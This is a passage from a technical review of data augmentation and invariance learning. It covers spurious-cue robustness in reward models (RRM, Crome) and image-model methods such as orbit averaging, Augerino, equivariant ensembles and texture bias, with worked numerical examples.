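| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 | 17.1 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 3.9 | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 4.9 → 5.5 | 21.9 → 16.6 |

With the penalty, the drop in accuracy from changes other than paraphrases also shrank in every category. But a smaller drop doesn't always mean a better reward model, since one that guessed at random would show no drop at all. On safety questions, the model with the penalty was less accurate on both the original and the transformed versions. In the other three categories, it was less accurate on the originals but gained 3 to 4 points on the transformed versions.

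The Chat Hard and Reasoning rows are also odd because the penalty did little or nothing for paraphrases, the change it targeted, but helped considerably with the other changes. It may have made the scores less sensitive to small text differences in general, which would also explain the lost accuracy on the originals. Using the paraphrases as ordinary training examples had a weaker effect. In the Chat category, it reduced the drop from other changes only to 12.7 points.

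### Re-pairing answers without editing them

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) creates new pairs by reusing answers to other questions, which avoids both naming the cues and writing edits. Suppose there are three questions, one each about bread, tax and chess, and each has a better and a worse answer. For the bread question, the method labels both bread answers as better than each of the four answers about tax and chess, which gives eight new pairs. It labels any two of those four answers as tied, which gives six more.

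In the original data, the preferred answer was the longer one about 60% of the time. In the eight new comparisons with a winner, the on-topic answer is longer about half the time, since all answers come from the same pool. Adding these to the original pair reduces the 60% to (0.6 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or 51%, before any filtering. The same calculation applies to bullet points, stock phrases and any other feature that doesn't depend on the question, including features nobody has thought of.

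Training on these pairs may not remove the causal link between such features and the preference, though Liu and colleagues claim that it does. The rule "choose the on-topic answer, and if both are on topic, choose the longer one" fits all the new pairs that have a winner and still relies on the bias in the original pairs. Experiments are needed to find out whether a reward model learns that rule or the intended one.

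RRM's training data grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million after augmentation and filtering. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from Chat Hard (51.5% to 65.6%), while Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A chatbot trained with the new scores wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. ODIN, a method that specifically targets length, gave shorter answers (1,559 characters) but a lower adjusted win rate of 48.3%. Removing the ties from RRM's training data lowered the win rate only to 51.7%, so most of the improvement must have come from the comparisons between on-topic and off-topic answers.

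In the most useful experiment on unnamed cues, the team added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data and trained both kinds of reward model. They then generated 8 or 64 answers to each test question, added the phrase to some of them at random, and had each reward model select the best. The RRM model selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary one did, although nothing in the method refers to the phrase. This is good evidence that the method helps with short, fixed phrases that don't depend on the question, but the experiment didn't test cues that do, such as a confident tone in medical answers.

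### Crome on changes it never trained on

Srivastava and colleagues trained Crome on both its edits and ties from unrelated questions, and compared it with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, all based on Gemma-2-9B and about 60,000 original pairs. These are the accuracies in percent for models that compare two answers directly:

| Reward model | Same source as training | RewardBench | reWordBench |
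|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

The three models were about equally good on data from the training source, so ordinary validation would not have shown the difference. On RewardBench, Crome's largest gain over RRM was in Safety, where it scored 87.1% to RRM's 74.7%. The gains were smaller with other base models, and with Qwen2.5-7B Crome did 3 points worse than RRM on Chat Hard. RRM beat the ordinary model by 1.3 points here, compared with 3.5 in its original paper, which used far more data.

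Crome did best on 21 of 23 reWordBench transformations, though its training targeted none of them. The benchmark was not public, so the team rebuilt it from its description. Part of Crome's lead comes from being much better at judging answers to begin with. It is also somewhat less sensitive to irrelevant changes. By the paper's measure, its accuracy fell by 19.8% between RewardBench and reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

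The team also tried other sources of ties. In one version, the generator rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its original style. These label-preserving edits gave the best results on reWordBench, while ties from unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. All the versions with ties did better than edits to real qualities alone, so those edits evidently didn't fully teach the reward model what to ignore.

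The quality of the generator mattered too. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits instead of Gemini, Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that Crome's strength doesn't come only from the generator's knowledge. That seems fair, but more than half of the original lead depended on using Gemini.

Selecting among more answers gives a reward model's rare errors more chances to matter. When the number of answers to choose from increased from 2 to 32, the share of selected answers that complied with harmful requests rose less with Crome (from 32.2% to 39.4%) than with the ordinary reward model (from 32.8% to 42.1%). The paper leaves open whether the method works for cues very different from anything in its edits and ties.

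*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of spurious attributes and Crome as strengthening that of the intended ones. Its own causal model separates the intention behind a prompt from an artifact that is independent of the prompt. RRM also assumes that artifacts depend only on the answers. Tables don't fit this division, because a table is relevant when the user asked for one and may be decoration otherwise. For such features, the developer has to specify the prompts for which the format should not matter and generate ties only for those.

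## Writing transformations into the training data

When a change is regular enough to program, nobody has to make each edit by hand. A few lines of code can mirror every photograph in a dataset with very little computation. But the program applies the same rule to every example, so a mistake in the rule can affect the whole training set.

### The procedure

In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) tested a standard program on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Setting up such a program requires four decisions.

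1. **The transformation.** This one mirrors photographs left to right and cuts out a slightly shifted part of each.
2. **Its range and probability.** It mirrors a photograph with probability 0.5 and picks the position of the cut at random.
3. **The label.** A mirrored ship is still a ship, so the label stays the same. A mirrored "turn left" sign needs the label "turn right", and if the label is an outline of the object, the program has to mirror the outline too.
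4. **When to apply it.** The program draws a new random change in every epoch, which is one pass through the training set. Over 30 epochs, the network sees each ship mirrored about 15 times, and nobody has to store the copies.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment 15 times with a ResNet-18. Augmentation raised test accuracy, especially when they used only half of the training data.

Let Q be the distribution from which the program draws a change g. For n examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, a model f and a loss L, training minimises

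(1/n) Σ E[L(f(gxᵢ), yᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the examples and E is the average over changes g drawn from Q. If the label has to change as well, g′yᵢ replaces yᵢ. Nobody needs to compute this average exactly, because the gradient for one random copy is an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

*The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) points out, however, that augmented examples depend on one another and no longer follow the original distribution. A network learns less about ships from a thousand altered copies of one photograph than from photographs of a thousand different ships.

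Text is harder to transform safely. Suppose a program deletes each word of a film review with a probability of 10% and keeps the label. For "This film is not good", it deletes "not" in one copy out of ten on average, which can leave "This film is good" with a negative label. If the program makes a new copy in each of 30 epochs, the chance that it deletes "not" at least once is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. The program gives no error message, so the developer may never notice.

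A list of protected words would keep "not" and "never", but other deletions could still change the meaning. "I wanted to like this film" becomes "I like this film" if the program deletes "wanted" and "to". The program's output therefore needs the same blind labelling as a language model's edits.

### What averaging over an orbit removes

A network might assign tumour probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7 to the four rotations of a microscope image of tissue. The mean is 0.7, and the deviations from it are 0.2, 0, −0.2 and 0, so the variance within this orbit is 0.08/4, or 0.02. All of this variance comes from the orientation of the image, which has no bearing on the diagnosis.

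Suppose that a second image gets 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.005. The variance of all eight outputs is 0.0525, which splits into two parts:

Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var f(gX)]

0.0525 = 0.04 + 0.0125.

Here f̄ is the *orbit average*, the mean output over all transformed versions of an input. The variance between the two orbit means is 0.04, and the average variance within the orbits is 0.0125. Replacing every output with its orbit's mean removes the variance within orbits and keeps the difference between the two samples.

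Chen and colleagues prove this for functions in general, including the training loss and its gradient. If a laboratory photographs each tissue sample in a random orientation, the loss depends partly on those orientations. Averaging over the rotations removes this noise without changing the expected loss. The noise from having only a few samples remains, and the laboratory can reduce it only by collecting more.

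The proof assumes that rotated images are exactly as common as the originals. This is reasonable for tissue on a slide but not for photographs of ships. If the first image occurred only in the orientation that gets 0.9, averaging would lower its expected output to 0.7. Chen and colleagues show that in such cases averaging reduces variance but adds bias, so augmentation may not help.

### Copies, consistency losses and averaging at test time

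A developer can apply the same transformation with different degrees of force. Suppose the first sample does contain a tumour, so the correct output y is 1. With squared error, the average loss over the four rotations is

E[(f(gx) − y)²] = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var f(gx)

0.11 = 0.09 + 0.02.

Training on transformed copies already penalises inconsistency because the within-orbit variance is part of the loss. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar result by Dao and colleagues for kernel classifiers, where the loss splits only approximately.

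A consistency loss gives the variance more weight by adding λ times the variance to the total, which becomes 0.09 + (1 + λ) × 0.02. A program can estimate the variance from pairs of copies, since the average squared difference between the model's outputs on two independently drawn copies is twice the variance. Averaging over the orbit at test time makes f̄ the model, and its outputs don't vary within an orbit.

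| Method | Loss in the example | Guarantee | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed copies | 0.09 + 0.02 | none | little per training step |
| Copies and a consistency loss, λ = 4 | 0.09 + 0.10 | none, but more pressure | about twice the computation per training step, and choosing λ |
| Orbit averaging at test time | 0.09 | exact invariance to the four rotations | four predictions for each new image |

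Lyle and colleagues stress that training on transformed copies doesn't generally produce an invariant model. They prove an exception for linear models with a convex loss, when the transformations form a group and act linearly on the input.

A consistency loss needs no labels, so a developer can also apply it to unlabelled images. But it can reduce accuracy, as it did on the original answers in Wu and colleagues' reward-model experiments.

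Orbit averaging makes any network invariant to these rotations, even an untrained one, because rotating the input only reorders the four outputs and so leaves their mean unchanged. Lyle and colleagues show that if the data are invariant and the loss is convex, averaging never increases the expected loss. With cross-entropy, for example, the four outputs have an average loss of 0.378, while their mean of 0.7 has a loss of 0.357. Averaging can still make a correct answer wrong. If the outputs were 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the upright image alone would give the right diagnosis, but the mean of 0.4 would not.

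The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the group. Four rotations are manageable, but a model that should ignore the order of ten items would need 3,628,800 predictions. Developers can average over a random sample instead, but they then lose the exact guarantee.

The guarantee also fails when the range of transformations is limited. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, point out that two versions of an image then have different neighbours to average over. If we average each tissue image only with its quarter turns to the left and right, the upright version gets (0.7 + 0.9 + 0.7)/3, or 0.77, and the upside-down version gets 0.63. Benton and colleagues found that training with a limited range still made networks nearly invariant in practice.

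### Augmentation as an experiment on a cue

Most photographs of cows show green pastures, and most photographs of camels show deserts. The country where a photograph is taken influences both the animal and the landscape, so the landscape becomes a spurious cue. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, argue that randomly changing the colours of existing photographs can simulate moving cows into the desert, like the random brightness changes for cats and dogs.

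Their condition for this to work compares two ways of making a picture. Let h_d be the features that depend on the setting, such as the colours of the landscape, and h_y those that depend on the label, such as the animal's shape. The picture is F(h_d, h_y). The augmentation must satisfy

aug(F(h_d, h_y)) = F(do(h_d), h_y),

where do(h_d) means that someone changes the setting's features at random before taking the picture. Transforming the finished picture must have the same effect as that experiment, without altering the features that depend on the label.

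One test of this idea used coloured handwritten digits, with one label for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that relied only on shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label for 80% and 90% of the digits in the two training sets, but for only 10% in the test set. Ordinary training gave 17.1% test accuracy. Randomly changing the digits' hue and position during training raised this to 74.1%, close to the 75% limit.

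To choose the augmentations, Ilse and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell which training source an image came from. They kept the augmentations that reduced this classifier's accuracy most, since these destroy the most information about the source. They then compared the chosen augmentations with applying all ten candidates at once. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | No augmentation | Chosen augmentations | All ten |
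|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7 | 95.9 | 70.5 |
| Coloured digits | 17.1 | 74.1 | 65.4 |
| Photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 67.1 | 74.9 | 58.8 |

Applying all the augmentations together was worse than no augmentation on two of the three datasets. Random rotations alone greatly reduced performance on the photos and drawings. Rotating a picture of a dog doesn't change its label, but dogs and people are usually upright in pictures, and the network had been using that orientation.

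The selection method has a related weakness, because an augmentation that destroys information about the source may also destroy relevant features. But in a simulation with five spurious and five relevant features, adding noise to several spurious features could reduce test error even when the noise also affected relevant ones.

Akbar and colleagues are more optimistic about augmentations that leave the true outcome function unchanged. They prove that, in a linear model with unlimited data, such augmentations never increase the bias caused by hidden common causes, and reduce it only if they disturb the spurious features.

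A small example shows both parts of the result. Let c be a hidden common cause, with

y = x₁ + c + noise, x₂ = c + noise,

where x₁ is independent of c and all variances are 1. Changing x₂ has no effect on y, but a regression gives x₂ a weight of 0.5 because it carries information about c. If a program adds random noise with variance v to x₂, the weight becomes 1/(2 + v). It falls to 0.25 for v = 2 and to 0.1 for v = 8, but never reaches zero. Adding the noise to some other feature that is unrelated to both c and y would leave the weight at 0.5.

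Akbar and colleagues therefore suggest using such augmentations generously, even when it is unclear which of them affect a spurious feature. The experiment with all ten augmentations seems to contradict this advice only because it measured accuracy on pictures in which orientation still helped to recognise a dog, whereas the theorem is about how well a model estimates the effect of x on y. Turning a dog doesn't change what it is, but a developer who expects upright pictures after deployment has a good reason to keep information about orientation.

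The theory also held in a test with real equipment. A screen showed tiny images, a camera captured them, and a light sensor recorded a voltage. A hidden variable controlled two lamps, one affecting the camera and the other affecting the sensor. Adding random noise to the images improved the estimate of their effect on the voltage, even though the relationship was usually not linear.

### Learning the range from data

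Finding a good range by trial and error means training a network for each candidate range. Augerino, a method by Benton and colleagues, instead adjusts the range during training. For rotations with a maximum angle θ, it draws a random number ε between −1 and 1 and rotates the image by θε. The loss then depends on θ as well as the network's weights, so gradient descent can change both.

The training loss alone gives no reason to widen the range, even when a wider range would improve accuracy on new digits. Widening it never lowers the best possible loss. A flexible network can fit a set of upright digits perfectly whether θ is 0 or 15 degrees, and the loss rises once θ is large enough to turn some 6s into 9s. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) reports that its model tends to switch the transformations off unless something counteracts this tendency.

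Augerino subtracts λθ² from the loss, where θ sets the range of transformations, so that wider ranges are rewarded. Where the loss is otherwise flat, even a small reward increases θ until the transformations start to cause errors. The labels therefore determine only the upper limit of the range, and the preference for invariance comes from the developer's choice to add the reward.

Benton and colleagues tested this on images of two video-game characters, rotated by up to 45 degrees from either upright or upside down. The label depended on the character and on which way up it was, so rotating an image by up to another 45 degrees never changed its label. Augerino learned approximately this range whether its initial range was too wide or too narrow. In a second test, the label was the angle of a photographed face, so any rotation would have made the label wrong. Augerino shrank the range from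 1 radian to 0.003 radians, or about 0.2 degrees.

Results on ordinary tasks were less clear. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.6% without augmentation, 92.6% with a standard fixed set of augmentations, and 93.8% with Augerino when it averaged over four copies of each image during training. With one copy, Augerino reached 92.2%, so its advantage over the fixed set seems to come from the averaging. For predicting the energies of molecules, where the right symmetries are known from physics, hand-chosen rotations and shifts gave a lower error than Augerino in all four comparisons. In one of them, the error was 52.7 without augmentation, 38.3 with Augerino and 36.5 with the hand-chosen set.

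The form of the reward also matters. The model in the 2022 paper on augmentation layers did not find the correct angle when it was trained with Augerino's reward. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2022) avoids a separate reward by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all weight settings, with each setting weighted by how plausible it was before training.

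To see why this can favour invariance, suppose that two training images are rotations of each other, both labelled "cat", and that a network with random weights labels any given image "cat" half of the time. If the two answers are independent, a quarter of the weight settings get both images right, compared with half for an invariant network, which always gives both images the same answer. The best weights fit both labels in either case, so the lowest training loss is the same, but the marginal likelihood is twice as high with invariance. If the labels differed, no invariant network could fit them, and the marginal likelihood with invariance would be zero.

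Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Immer and colleagues approximate it from the fit and curvature of the loss around the trained weights. Averaging over S transformed copies takes about S times as much computation as for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet reached 85.2% accuracy without learned invariance, 87.7% with Augerino and 92.0% with their method. These comparisons don't include the usual hand-chosen flips and crops, so they don't show that learning the range is better than a good manual choice.

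The developer still has to choose which kinds of transformation the method may use. On a version of CIFAR-10 with rescaled images, the network sometimes learned to ignore shifts instead of changes in size. Immer and colleagues think this happened because their method sampled horizontal and vertical scaling independently, while the images had been scaled in both directions together.

Using a single range for the whole dataset is another limitation. A 0 keeps its label at any rotation but a 6 doesn't, so the range for both has to be narrow enough for the 6s. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) addresses this by learning a separate distribution of transformations for each class. But a range that suits one class can still reduce accuracy on another, as the crops of cars did on ImageNet.

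## How far an invariance learned from augmentation reaches

Augmentation changes only the examples in the training set, and only in the ways the developer chose. After deployment, a tissue classifier trained with quarter turns may receive a slide turned by 30 degrees, a type of tissue that always had the same orientation in training, or an image from a new scanner. The developer may also hope that a network trained to ignore orientation will ignore the colour of the stain. Each case needs its own evidence, because a network can handle one and fail at another.

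### Angles that training left out

Networks can usually handle a change at a new strength if training included similar strengths. Gerken and Kessel (2024) tested this in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* with ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks that start from different random weights. They trained the ensembles on small pictures of clothes, each turned to 4, 8 or 16 evenly spaced angles, and then tested them on pictures rotated by random angles. With 16 training angles, over 90% of the random rotations left the ensemble's answer unchanged. The share was lower with fewer training angles.

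They also prove a bound for an idealised ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks:

|f̄(x) − f̄(gx)| ≤ ε C(x).

Here f̄ is the ensemble's output and ε is the largest distance between any rotation and the nearest one used in training. C(x) depends on the input but not on the rotation. A picture can be up to 45 degrees from the nearest training angle when there are 4 of them, and up to 11.25 degrees when there are 16. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) extends the argument to outputs that should turn with the input, such as directions of movement.

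The bound is of little use when training covers only part of the circle, because the gap is then large. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, tested such gaps with networks that predict the result of a robot's action. Wang trained them on a slice of orientations, such as 0 to 90 degrees, and tested them on rotated copies of one test set. Without augmentation, the error in the worst unseen orientation was 12.7 times the error in the trained slice in a two-dimensional task, and 17.2 times in a three-dimensional one. Augmentation over the whole group reduced the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46.

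So most of the failure came from missing orientations, and a program that supplies them repairs most of it. Networks with the symmetry built in had a ratio of 1.00, as their equations require, but an even error isn't necessarily small. In the three-dimensional task, the squared error of the network with built-in symmetry was still 43% of the error from predicting no change. Wang ran everything on a laptop, so the exact ratios may not carry over to larger systems.

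### Classes that rarely or never changed

A change in lighting affects images of cats and dogs in much the same way. A network trained on thousands of images of cats in different light might therefore learn to ignore lighting for dogs too, even if its training data includes only a few dogs.

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this on handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They removed examples until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5, then rotated each remaining picture once by a random angle. They also made two other versions of the data, one varying the background brightness and the other the stroke thickness. They repeated this for 30 random choices of which characters were common.

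To measure invariance, they compared the network's predicted probabilities before and after a new random change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and 0.23 if they go from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%. For all three kinds of change, the average divergence was higher for smaller classes, so the invariance had transferred poorly from common characters to rare ones.

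Showing the rare characters more often late in training helped, but the trend remained. Repetition doesn't add new rotations of those characters. In another test, every class had the same number of original characters, and the larger classes differed only in having more transformed versions of them. The trend was the same, which suggests that the variety of transformations within a class matters more than the number of different characters.

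If the change is easy to program, the developer can avoid this problem by applying it to the rare classes as well. Many changes are hard to program, such as putting a rare animal in a new landscape. For such changes, Zhou and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the variation in the data without using class labels, then used it to alter examples from the rare classes. This made the classifier more invariant and more accurate on those classes. The researchers didn't try this for rotation because they knew of no similar network that had learned to rotate pictures.

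Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, looked at a simpler case, in which one class is missing a single orientation. They rotated handwritten digits to eight angles and removed, for example, every upright 5 from the training set, leaving 5s at the other seven angles and the other digits at all eight. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did considerably worse on the missing upright digits than on ordinary test digits. Using more angles helped, but training for more than 1,000 epochs didn't.

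Their explanation relies on the fact that very wide networks behave like kernel regression, which predicts an image's label from its similarity to the training images. Take two digits, A with the label +1 and B with the label −1, each upright and upside down. Remove the upright A and predict its label from the other three images. Suppose that an image has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.3 to the other orientation of the same digit. The prediction then depends on how similar the two digits are to each other:

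| Similarity between A and B | Error | Prediction for the missing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | +0.18, correct |
| 0.6 | 3.02 | −2.02, wrong |

B keeps its label when turned upside down, but the calculation never applies this fact to A. If A looks more like B than like its own upside-down version, the prediction is wrong.

The general formula assumes that the images of the two digits alternate around a circle:

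error = (1/λ_N) / mean(1/λ).

The λs are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities. Each corresponds to a repeating pattern of labels around the circle, and λ_N corresponds to the correct pattern here, which alternates between +1 and −1. The eigenvalues are 1.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.1 in the first row of the table, and 2.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 in the second. The predicted label is correct if the error is below 1. Moving the classes further apart increases λ_N, and adding angles gives the missing image closer neighbours from its own class. Both changes reduce the error without the model learning that rotation doesn't matter.

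Real digits don't alternate neatly around a circle, so the theory needs rough approximations. It still predicted how an ordinary trained network's accuracy rises with the number of angles. The rise was gradual, with no point at which the network suddenly began to treat all rotations alike. One type of convolutional network did much better than the others on missing rotations, although its equations guarantee invariance only to shifts. Perin and Deny suspect that it recognises local shapes that rotated copies share.

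Judging by these results, Abu-Mostafa may have been optimistic in suggesting that a network could learn from shifted pictures of chairs to ignore the position of trees. However, his method penalises inconsistent outputs directly, and neither team tested such a penalty.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A network can give the right answer in every orientation and still use different features for each one. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained small fully connected networks to classify handwritten digits, excluding 9, at quarter-turn rotations. Some networks used only augmentation, some added a consistency loss, and some had the symmetry built in. For rotated copies of the same digit, the team compared the networks' raw scores, from which a classifier computes its probabilities, and their saliency maps, which mark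 the pixels that most influenced an answer. A saliency similarity of 1 means the marked pixels turned exactly with the digit.

| Method | Accuracy | Squared difference in raw scores | Similarity of saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and consistency loss | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Built-in symmetry | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |

Networks trained with augmentation alone had almost the same accuracy as those with built-in symmetry, but they relied on different parts of a digit depending on its orientation. Blending the digits even slightly with pictures of clothes made the augmented networks much less consistent across rotations, while the other two kinds of network stayed consistent. The networks had only about 230,000 weights and no convolutions, so the experiment isn't strong evidence about today's large image models.

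The consistency loss fixed the inconsistency but reduced accuracy by 6 points. Moskalev and colleagues found that it made the networks less sensitive to input changes of every kind, not only rotations. They also prove that such a penalty cannot increase a linear model's greatest sensitivity to its input, but this doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. Suppose a model computes 3x₁ − x₂ from the brightness of two pixels, and a mirror reflection swaps them. The penalty alone would turn the model into x₁ + x₂. The model would stop responding to differences between the two pixels, as intended, but would respond as strongly as before if both became brighter, so the broader loss of sensitivity in the real networks must have another cause.

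### Ensembles that are more consistent than their members

Averaging several networks can produce consistent answers without a penalty. Suppose one network computes 3x₁ − x₂ and another computes its mirror image, −x₁ + 3x₂. Their outputs are 14 and −2 for the input (5, 1), and −2 and 14 for the mirrored input (1, 5). Neither network is invariant, but their average is 6 both times. With random initial weights, a network and its mirror image are equally likely starting points, and they remain equally likely after training if the training set contains every picture together with its mirror image.

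Gerken and Kessel prove a general version of this, in which the ensemble's average output is equivariant at every stage of training and for every input, however unlike the training data. The proof assumes an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks, a squared-error loss and a finite group. Every epoch must also include all transformed versions of every training example, which random augmentation doesn't ensure.

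*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes several of these assumptions. Its proof covers networks of ordinary width, random augmentation and continuous groups such as all rotations. The result still concerns the average over infinitely many networks. It also requires two main conditions. The distribution of initial weights must have the same symmetry as the task, which normally distributed weights can satisfy. The architecture must also be able to represent the transformed version of any network it can represent. A convolutional network whose filters cover an asymmetric set of pixels fails this condition for rotations, because a rotated filter would need pixels outside that set.

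Gerken and Kessel tested how close finite ensembles come to exact invariance. In one experiment, they trained networks to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, which doesn't change when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. For random inputs far outside the training range, the predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied between rotations by about 0.8% of the typical energy, compared with 82% for individual networks. Some of these ensembles had 10,000 members, which would be impractical for large models.

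In another experiment, the training images showed clothes and the test images showed handwritten digits. Each digit's score was the number of its rotated versions that received the same answer as the unrotated one. That count includes the unrotated digit, which always matches itself, so the percentages below exclude it.

| Method | 4 angles | 16 angles |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, single network | 80% | 78% |
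| Augmentation, ensemble of 100 | 95% | 95% |
| Built-in symmetry | 100% | 94% |

The built-in symmetry was exact only for quarter turns. Smaller turns don't map each pixel exactly onto another, so the program has to interpolate, which slightly changes the image. On images of bowel tissue, combining as few as five networks gave more consistent answers than using a single network.

The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier results, because Moskalev and colleagues tested individual networks, and Perin and Deny removed some of the rotations that the theorem requires. It also doesn't guarantee correct answers. A good ensemble of clothes classifiers will give a handwritten 3 the same label at every angle, even though no clothing label is right. Halving the permitted deviation from exact invariance takes about four times as many networks.

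Recent papers therefore look for ways to get this benefit without training a large ensemble. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) averages one network's weights from late in training, and reports better equivariance on five vision datasets with seven models. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) derives conditions under which augmentation gives exact equivariance in networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) shows that augmentation combined with regularization can make a trained model equivariant. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) finds that augmentation and a built-in constraint have the same best solutions for deep linear networks with squared error, but notes that this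 is generally not true of more complicated models or other losses.

### Repainting photographs to make texture useless

Texture has no simple transformation group. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested networks on pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs chose either the shape label or the texture label, it chose shape 22% of the time. The team then used a style-transfer program to repaint the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, and kept the labels. A network trained on these pictures chose shape 81% of the time. It was also more robust to many kinds of distortion that had not occurred in training.

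This is some of the best evidence that an invariance learned from augmentation can extend beyond the exact changes the augmentation makes. But the 81% excludes answers that matched neither cue, so a network can score higher by losing texture information without getting better at recognising shapes.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) found that much simpler augmentations, such as colour distortion, noise and blur, also made networks rely more on shape, while random cropping made them rely more on texture. None of these augmentations needs a description of texture. However, noise and blur also damage fine texture directly, so the result doesn't show that a network learned to ignore texture from changes to other features.

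### When removing one cue makes another more harmful

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) tests networks on data with several spurious cues at once. One of its datasets, UrbanCars, has two types of car (4,000 training pictures of each, according to the supplement), each with a typical background and nearby object. Another dataset adds watermarks to ImageNet photographs. The paper reports that reducing reliance on one cue often increased reliance on another, and that even large foundation models struggled with several cues.

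*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a different explanation for part of this pattern. In a simple linear model, each feature has a strength of log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is how often it agrees with the label in training. A feature that agrees 88% of the time has a strength of about 2, and one that agrees 95% of the time has a strength of about 3. The model is right if the features that point to the correct label have a greater total strength than those that point away from it.

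Suppose the relevant feature has a strength of 2, the background 2 and a watermark 3. Randomizing a cue in all the training pictures reduces its strength to zero. For pictures in which the relevant feature is intact, the totals are:

| Test picture | No cue randomized | Background randomized | Both randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the label | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the background misleads | 3 | 5 | 2 |
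| Only the watermark misleads | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Both cues mislead | −3 | −1 | 2 |

Randomizing the background during training makes the model fail on pictures with a misleading watermark, although the watermark's strength hasn't changed. The model has lost the background cues that used to push it towards the correct answer on those pictures. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model now relies more on the watermark. To test that, a developer has to change only the watermark and measure how much the score moves, both before and after the training change.

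Alavi's experiments mostly agree with this model. In photographs of birds, both the background and a watermark predicted the type of bird. Randomizing only the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing only the watermark reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group of pictures still improved from 66.5% to 93.4% when only the background was randomized, to 85.8% when only the watermark was, and to 98.2% when both were.

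A larger experiment used pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues, such as coloured borders and tints. Randomizing four of the cues reduced accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures in which only the other four were misleading. In a version with four cues, those that training had not randomized still had an average effect of 5.27 on the score, compared with 0.10 for the randomized ones. So learning to ignore some cues did not teach the networks to ignore the rest, much as the models trained on inserted words did not get better at negations. But the cues were quite different from one another, and randomizing many different watermarks might still make a network ignore a new one.

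The preprint has a single author, who used AI tools for the theory, the experiments and their interpretation, so independent replication would be valuable. Two other papers fit the preprint's main warning. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, describes the interactions between these shortcuts as unknown. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that passing a test for a known shortcut doesn't show that a model now uses relevant features.

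Covering every known cue helps only if the edits actually change those cues. On UrbanCars, Alavi's method raised accuracy on the worst group from 20.0% to 94.1% with exact replacements of the background and the nearby object, but only to 72.0% with edits from an image generator. The generated edits rarely damaged the main object, but of those that passed the automatic checks, only 14% to 43%, depending on the dataset, had changed the background to the other type.

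## Building a symmetry into the architecture

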